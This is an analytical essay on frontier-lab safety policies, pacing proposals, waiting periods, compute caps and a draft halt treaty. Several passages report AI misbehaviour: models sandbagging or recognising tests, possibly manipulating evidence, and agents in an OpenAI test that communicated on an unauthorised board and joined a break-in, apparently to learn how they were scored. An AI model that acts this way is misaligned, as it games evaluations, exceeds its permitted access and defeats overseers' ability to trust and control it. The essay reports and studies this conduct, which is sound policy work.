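Labs have had trouble with the tests from the start. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It also admitted that it could not provide the safety margin in the original policy, which called for tests that would detect danger while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale short of the danger level. Nobody could predict abilities that precisely, so Anthropic replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, which was probably true for the models of 2024.

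Automated AI research is harder to test for than help with weapons, because the danger lies in the speed of a whole company's progress. Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is a plausible cause and the doubling happens in a way that seems likely to cause even greater acceleration.

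Doubling means achieving two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a field that normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is five times the pace of 2024, sustained for several months, although a "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also count. A company could therefore triple its pace and pass Anthropic's speed threshold while remaining well short of OpenAI's.

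METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI, is very close to Anthropic's threshold. But METR's baseline ran to October 2025, whereas Anthropic compares with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Outsiders with rare access to the company could therefore say only that it may have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had conceded in February that ruling out its earlier version of this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

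A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes the problem or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts consider whether models have manipulated the evidence. Both instructions are sensible but hard to follow. For example, a tester who doesn't know how much a model is hiding has no obvious way to set the upper limit.

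The tests work better when success is easy to see. In August 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model, Astra, on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, and while taking it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

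No one needs to trust Astra to accept that result, because the attack either works or it doesn't. A good test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score can't prove that it lacks one, and a developer that wants to keep going relies on low scores. As models get better at recognising tests, it becomes less safe to assume that evidence of the most worrying abilities will arrive in time.

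### Anthropic gives up the promise to stop alone

Anthropic made the plainest promise of the three companies in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

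Anthropic changed the thresholds long before it changed the promise. In October 2024, it downgraded the trigger that supporters of a conditional pause had suggested a year earlier, a model's ability to replicate without help. Reaching that threshold would now prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at that level. But the same revision added a threshold for AI research.

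The two revisions of 2025 kept the promise but changed what Anthropic had to do to meet it. In March Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split the one for AI research in two. It also dropped a commitment to have tests ready for the next danger level by the time it built models at the current one. In May it narrowed the security standard for the next danger level, so that it would not have to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers at that level came mostly from large numbers of outside users and from models sabotaging work inside the company, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little risk. That may well be right, but lowering the standard also makes a company less likely to have to pause.

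On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the unconditional promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards fall in the second category, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It cites the familiar fear of stopping alone and adds that a careful developer who fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it, and acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

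Anthropic retains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so Anthropic no longer promises to stop because of biological weapons risks. Under the first, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so it requires Anthropic to give up no more than that lead. The second resembles a reciprocal pledge. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it meets their standard.

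The two commitments do not cover the case that originally worried Anthropic, a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The first does not apply in a close race, and a single careless rival releases Anthropic from the second. If, as Amodei himself estimates, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, this is the situation to expect.

The later revisions did not restore the promise. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to call for outside review. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological weapons. In July it said the threshold for AI research is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic reasoned that this threshold is meant to catch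 the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress may continue at the same pace.

Anthropic's case for the February change is strongest if a lone pause would achieve nothing. But a promise to stop can influence rivals and lawmakers before the developer has to keep it, by showing them what the developer thinks the danger requires. Anthropic relies on this kind of influence when it defends the race to the top. Its six-week delay to pretraining in November shows that a lab can hold back without a rule forcing it to, but its rivals had no way to count on that restraint in advance.

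### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 revision, by contrast, still contains the instruction to halt at Critical for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI, but it shortened the list of abilities that could trigger a halt. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and reduced nuclear weapons and self-replication to research subjects without thresholds. It said it understood the danger from self-replication too poorly to set a threshold for it. In a separate May 2026 document on complying with new laws, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

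Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions are weaker than they look. The first is easy to meet once a rival has released a dangerous model with few protections, because criminals can already use that model and a second adds little to the risk. The last ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful company in the market. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, makes a more basic objection, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

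Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) makes an even weaker commitment. If a model could give serious help to someone misusing it, DeepMind must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it to the public, but not before using it internally or developing it further. If a model could accelerate or automate AI research, the safeguards must also be in place before high-risk internal use, but still not before further development. Only poor security for the model's weights could hold up development, and DeepMind may count its security as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

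The April version did add a precaution at lower capability levels. Once DeepMind can't rule out that a model's stealth and situational awareness could let it undermine human control, the company will regularly assess the risk from using it internally. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, welcomed the change but noted that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

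DeepMind takes rivals into account in its ordinary risk assessments, without a special clause. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, its assessors may conclude that releasing another adds little risk. Anthropic permits the same reasoning, but its board and the trust must approve that reasoning when it plays a major part in the decision.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
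|---|---|---|---|
| Does it promise to stop development alone? | Only with a clear lead, for models that could automate AI research | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified safeguards | No, except possibly over weak security |
| Can careless rivals weaken the duty? | Yes, with approval from the board and the trust | Yes, with public notice and safeguards above the rival's | Yes, as part of an ordinary risk assessment |
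| Who decides? | Chief executive and a safety officer | Leadership, on advice from an internal group | An internal governance body |

Each of these allowances makes sense for one company considering one model, but together they let a single careless developer lower the standard for everyone, because each of the others can correctly say that its own model adds little to the danger. DeepMind more or less concedes the problem when it writes that some safeguards are much less useful to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

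### The first Critical model

OpenAI is the only company that has publicly had to apply its strictest rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Separately, after the Hugging Face break-in, it had stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back a large training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and said the safeguards were good enough for release. It launched Astra two days later, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026).

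This case is very encouraging for supporters of threshold pauses. The tests found the ability before release, and OpenAI delayed work on its most valuable product while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also ran tests with tempting but forbidden targets, modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The previous model pursued the targets 56% of the time and Astra never did, though Astra may have recognised the trap. OpenAI also devoted substantial computing power to safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

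But OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, though a reader of its 2025 framework might have expected it to. OpenAI had also written in that framework that it expected to update the rules before any model became Critical. According to Constantin, the rewriting was under way in mid-August, when Astra was already close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI can correctly reply that the order to halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it had them in place by the time it declared Astra Critical. This exposes a weakness in the rule, because OpenAI decides both when a model officially crosses the threshold and when the safeguards are sufficient. If it always announces both together, the order to halt will never apply. The timing may be innocent, since careful testing takes weeks, but an outsider could not tell from the announcements.

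It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both Astra's results and the break-in as reasons for concern. The two-week stop in training followed the break-in, so an accident may have contributed more to the stop than the policy did.

Labs criticized for repeatedly changing their thresholds can fairly reply that the early ones were guesses about models nobody had built. A company that never revised them might stop for a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Some of the revisions added thresholds. But the labs can't show that they would have made the same changes if no money had depended on them. A law such as Illinois's, which can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, discourages violations but also gives every developer a reason to commit to less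 in the framework.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed thresholds that all labs would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each successive level that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Shared thresholds address the problem of competition, because no lab would fall behind by obeying them. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold lies or how a lab would pass.

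The second gap is harder to fill. The usual proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind requires one before it releases a model that has reached its critical levels. Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its early policies listed the controls each danger level would require, but it found such lists too rigid for future models and now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety in whatever way fits the model. Such an argument can address dangers that no list anticipated, but someone has to judge it, and Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what a good one looks like. It thinks the best judges would probably be third parties with authority over every frontier developer.

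Amodei now wants the government to have that authority. His June proposal covered only releases, but by November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he had extended it to training and internal use when a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a well-defined process, so that they could not block a model arbitrarily or in secret. Such a power would close the gap in the labs' frameworks, since a regulator could stop careless companies as well as careful ones.

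Lifland and the AI Futures Project support giving the government this power, but they think safety cases are the wrong way to set the pace of AI development for now. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials would have to make contested judgement calls about which models to block. He expects "many huge problems" but still favours the power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks to the public against their own benefits.

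This method could fail. Suppose a lab submits a safety case for a model that is better than its own staff at AI research, and the case rests mainly on good behaviour in tests. If the regulator accepts it, they may approve a model that behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. A regulator who insists on better evidence may have to reject every such model, because nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence. The rule would then amount to a halt that no legislature knowingly voted for, and the lab would have a strong incentive to argue that its own case was the exception.

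Amodei has reason to be more hopeful about safety cases, since he expects alignment research to produce results much sooner than Lifland does. For now, Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. An inspector could measure that without first deciding whether a model is safe.

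## Slowing down without stopping

Lifland's limit on computing power is one way of pacing AI, which means deliberately slowing the growth of its capabilities without stopping it. A threshold pause begins only after a model tests as dangerous, but pacing can begin at any time and also slows work on harmless models. Unlike a halt, pacing lets labs keep training stronger models, though they finish them later. A short stop can still be a way of pacing, because a lab that postpones one training run while its researchers continue their other work has only slowed down overall.

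Amodei used the word more loosely in September 2026, in the first of his two essays on the subject. He wanted companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. A lab that did its safety work quickly could meet that standard without slowing down, whereas a speed limit would slow it regardless. But Amodei also wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and added that progress would "still seem fast".

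### From a petition to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development. In July, employees of AI companies made a more specific request in the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The petition had 1,171 signatures in July and 1,386 by mid-September.

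The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later but did not ask anybody to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about the right moment could sign the same text. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

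The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same month. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Amodei was struck that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. Milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic, and he thought every lab should act as if this one had happened to it.

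Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September because of the break-in and the acceleration of AI research. First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do whether or not others followed. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that parts of this second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Third, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify the other side's compliance. The steps need not happen in that order.

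Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the September call. Their support matters, since the second step cannot work without their companies. But it committed them to little, because nobody had yet proposed a specific limit that a company would have to obey.

### What the White House agreed to

The first agreement to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump, who opposes new AI rules, signed it on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company xAI. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

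*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

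None of these four layers limits speed, so a company could adopt them all and still double its pace. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which is a small part of Amodei's second step. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Both involve outside checking, but an auditor who reviews a company's controls does not necessarily have an employee's access to its training runs.

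Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duties, although its signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

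*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies set dates for their promises in December. By 31 December 2026, each is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in force and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

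Amodei's third step has made less progress. In a footnote to his November essay, he praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments deal with an accident, but it wouldn't slow either of them down. The president was unwilling to go further, according to the headline of The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on 2 October.

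### How a waiting period works

On 30 November Amodei published a legislative outline with five principles. The first three cover risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and belong to practice reform. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fifth is pacing frontier development as a whole.

The speed limit is the most specific new proposal. In a passage quoted by Lifland, Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement (RSI) covers a wide range of activities. At one end, labs have used AI for years to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other end, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A law against all AI assistance would forbid ordinary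 engineering, while a law against only full RSI might take effect too late.

Amodei proposes that for perhaps 60 to 90 days after a lab develops a significantly more capable model, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. The lab could keep doing research with its older models, so the rule would delay when each improvement starts to speed up the next.

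An example with invented numbers shows how these delays build up. Suppose a lab needs eight months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of the research that leads to the one after it. Suppose also that the lab has to wait two months before using each new model for research.

| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
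| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

The second model is only a month late because the lab keeps working during the wait, at half the speed the new model would have allowed. But the delays add up, and by the fourth model they total more than the waiting period. The rule also has more effect as research speeds up. It lengthens the interval before the second model by a quarter, from four months to five, and doubles the interval before the fourth. If models contributed nothing to research, the rule would cause no delay. This makes it useful as a speed limit, because the danger it addresses also grows with how much models contribute.

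The wait would give outsiders time to examine a model before it helps to build another. How much they could do would depend on the length of the wait. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took more than eleven weeks, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the study did, and a 90-day wait would have left less than two weeks to act on the results. Safety researchers could also use the new model during the wait, since the rule as Amodei words it covers only work that improves capabilities. This might help them catch up somewhat with capabilities researchers, who would be using an older model.

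The two kinds of work won't always be easy to tell apart. Research that makes a model better at following complicated instructions may improve its alignment, but also makes it a better research assistant. Someone would have to inspect what the company's staff and agents were doing, and embedded evaluators could do this.

The word "significantly" is another difficulty. A lab could avoid most of the delay by releasing an improvement in ten small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait. The agency could prevent this by adding up the steps or by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

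### How much time each measure buys

The AI Futures Project estimated how far these measures would push back two milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. The other is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports the results as medians:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
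|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second milestone moves further than the first, as the later models did in the example above.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland calls both assumptions generous. Neither is likely, because Congress has passed no such law and Amodei proposed to cover only significantly more capable models. A law that took effect later or exempted small improvements would cause less delay. The results also depend on how much AI speeds up research, which METR could estimate only roughly even from inside Anthropic. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

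Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would adopt the 14-day wait as an experiment for new frontier models. Lifland calls the effect "non-negligible" and thinks the practice would be useful in itself, since no lab has much experience of holding a finished model back from its own researchers. But the estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI is taking over research, which is when waiting would set the company back most. If only Anthropic waits, the rule delays the first dangerous model anywhere by no more than Anthropic's lead over the next lab, and may not delay it at all if another lab is ahead.

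Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In the AI Futures Project's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about a twentieth of the time the run was on hold. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so much shorter than the postponement largely because Anthropic continued the rest of its research and development, so its researchers could keep improving their methods and apply them when the run began. The postponement also happens only once, whereas the 14-day waiting period applies to each new model.

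The six weeks can still be useful. If Anthropic's staff find a serious fault in their training methods during that time, they can correct it before using the computing power, and the next model will be safer even if it arrives on nearly the same date. But this is an argument for doing safety work before a training run, and it would be a mistake to count the whole six weeks as a slowdown.

The 60-to-90-day wait Amodei first suggested would gain much less time than the extra year or two he says he wants for alignment work. It would delay the point at which AI fully automates its own research by about two months, and the later milestone by less than half a year. The agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei's other principles might add to the delay.

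### Limits on computing power for research

The AI Futures Project favors waiting periods and also supports caps on computing power for AI research and development. Automated research uses a lot of computing power, both to run the agents that propose ideas and write code and to train models that test those ideas. A cap would limit both. A lab with an excellent automated researcher could still be unable to run a million copies of it.

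A waiting period therefore slows research by limiting which models a lab can use, while a cap slows it by limiting how much work those models can do. A regulator could apply both, and each would make up for a weakness in the other. For instance, a lab that releases its improvements in small steps to avoid the wait would still have to stay under the cap.

Lifland prefers caps to safety cases because an inspector can measure computing power, but this is difficult when labs can use the same chips to serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. Counting the chips in a data centre doesn't tell an inspector how many are being used for research. The company's records would, if the company kept them honestly. A company might also describe an experiment as product maintenance, or learn from customers' use of its models in ways the cap doesn't cover.

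A fixed cap would also loosen over time, because better algorithms let researchers do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites a rate for training at which the required computation halves every eight months. If research became more efficient at the same rate, a lab could do nearly three times as much under the same cap after a year. To keep research at a steady level, a regulator would have to cut the cap by almost two thirds over that year. Companies would probably fight every cut, and officials would need to know how fast private methods were improving to set the size of each one.

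### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often against smaller competitors. Amodei had written in September that Anthropic kept advocating regulation even though this led to similar accusations.

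The suspicion has some basis. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes pacing attractive to labs that fear falling behind, but it also means that the companies now in front could expect to stay there with the government's help. If the leading companies in another industry asked to agree on how quickly they would improve their products, their customers would have good reason to worry. Large companies can also afford tests and evaluators more easily than small ones.

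A waiting period would nevertheless be a strange way for a leading lab to entrench itself, because it most slows the company that would gain the most from using its newest model for research, usually the one with the best model. A start-up years behind the frontier might not have to wait at all. The objection applies more to a cap, since one set in proportion to each company's present computing power would preserve the existing order. An equal cap for every company might instead let smaller labs catch up.

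Much therefore depends on who sets the numbers. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, but an agency trying to please the labs would have no reason to do so. If its staff came from the labs or hoped to work for them, Karpf's worry about evaluators would apply to them too. Trump's alternative of letting companies police themselves has the merit of placing no burden on competitors who didn't sign the Accord. But it gives the companies that did sign even more control over their own rules than Amodei's law would.

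### Why Amodei would slow down but not pause

In November Amodei gave three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. The third is a reason not to give up on AI altogether, but a developer can't use it to decide how long to wait. The first two are reasons against any delay, including the delays Amodei proposes. They favour pacing over a pause only if a short delay does much less harm than a long one, or if the long one adds too little safety.

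Delay matters to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a slowdown will lead to deaths that faster progress would have prevented. But Carlsmith's calculation suggests that the benefits alone can't rule out a pause. If a year's delay has to cut the risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, two months would have to cut it by only about 0.02 to 0.17 points. Someone who thinks the danger justifies slowing down will probably expect a well-used year to meet the higher threshold too.

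That leaves the race with China as the main argument for keeping the delay short. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, the most that Amodei usually expects, a two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it, provided Chinese labs kept to their present speed, and a five-month delay could use up most of it. This is why Amodei pairs pacing with export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. If the controls lengthen the lead, American labs can slow down for longer without losing it.

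Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same short lead. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, the United States would lose its lead long before then unless China agreed to slow down too. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that domestic measures would be enough, but admits that Amodei never says so explicitly.

Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk should be. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk, and in November that the right choices could make it "very small". Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% would greatly reduce it without making it very small. Somebody could accept the first claim, support every pacing measure Amodei proposes, and still agree with Lifland that making the risk very small will take an international agreement.

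The other part is a forecast about alignment research. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and labs expect AI to speed up safety research as it speeds up everything else. If so, a few months of research near the end could achieve as much as years of earlier work. Lifland has considered the labs' plans for this and finds them "nebulous". He still does not expect anyone to know within a year or two, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Nobody has shown that automated researchers can solve alignment problems whose answers people can't easily check, and that work would have to go fastest for Amodei to be right.

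Even on Amodei's forecast, the domestic version of the plan has little room for error. He hopes for a delay of at least a year, which he estimates would use up the whole American lead unless export controls extend that lead or China agrees to slow down too.

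## Halts that depend on an international agreement

A treaty halt stops frontier development in all the major countries through a binding, verified agreement. It is meant to remove the constraint on Amodei's plan, which is that a country slowing down alone can do so only until its lead runs out. Countries that stop together could in principle stay stopped for decades.

Some people who support halting frontier AI development by treaty demand that governments negotiate one now, while others say that labs may keep building until one exists. A person can hold either view without the other, because the first is about what governments should do and the second is about what companies may do. For example, a protester who wants a treaty may also want OpenAI to stop immediately, and a lab executive may sincerely promise to obey a treaty but do nothing to bring one about.

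A lab that would stop only under a treaty is in practice planning to continue if its leaders think a treaty is unlikely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

### What a draft treaty would prohibit

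Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

The draft treaty's central article would forbid member countries to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit work that materially advances toward it. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict before training whether a model will have that ability, so Scher and colleagues limit the number of computing operations instead. The treaty would treat unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

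| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval in advance from US and Chinese inspectors at the site; only methods on an approved list |
| Over 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Over 10^23, when training a model from before the treaty further | Prohibited |

These limits are low. The draft prohibits training altogether at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Companies could keep running those models for customers. The treaty's technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars.

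To enforce the limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's start to find these clusters, consolidate them and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

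The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Working at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do a small training run in secret, but a prohibited one would take years. However, Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 chips and are unsure about 1,000.

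New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes one of the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and the treaty's governing council could limit how many chips the world makes in a year.

Limiting the size of training runs would not by itself stop AI from improving, because better algorithms would keep reducing the operations needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could achieve with 10^22 operations what had taken 10^24, without having to tell anyone. A single idea can also save years at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language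 models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

The draft therefore also bans research that would significantly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train. It bans work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across computers outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

The restrictions on research are the most intrusive part of the treaty, since member countries would have to stop people from publishing or even teaching some kinds of computer science. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last. They also concede that a government could misuse its powers to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the present race could leave a handful of people in control of superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom.

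### Inspections and countries that refuse to join

A member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the request needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which would initially consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft's inspections, gives the host no right to refuse, yet no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under it (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Each side would have to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

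Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from its members, while members could trade chips with one another under supervision. This would give outsiders a strong reason to join. If an outsider still seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat deters better if the treaty states it openly, and that countries already act this way, as the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme show.

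The weak point is that any single member may decide that "credible evidence" justifies an attack on another member or an outsider, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A country that the United States wrongly suspected would have little protection, and a mistaken strike by one nuclear power on another could itself be a catastrophe.

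### A statement with two conditions and a plan with dates

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is much shorter. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". None of the heads of the US frontier labs signed it, but tens of thousands of other people had by the time Scher and colleagues published their draft.

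The statement's condition about the public could keep a ban in place even if the safety problem were solved, for example because people feared for their jobs. The statement also prohibits only superintelligence, so a lab could train ever stronger models and say that none of them was superintelligent yet. The draft treaty would stop development earlier, before AI can automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could recognise the last safe step.

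The AI Futures Project would stop frontier AI development much later. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out the group's recommendation, Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

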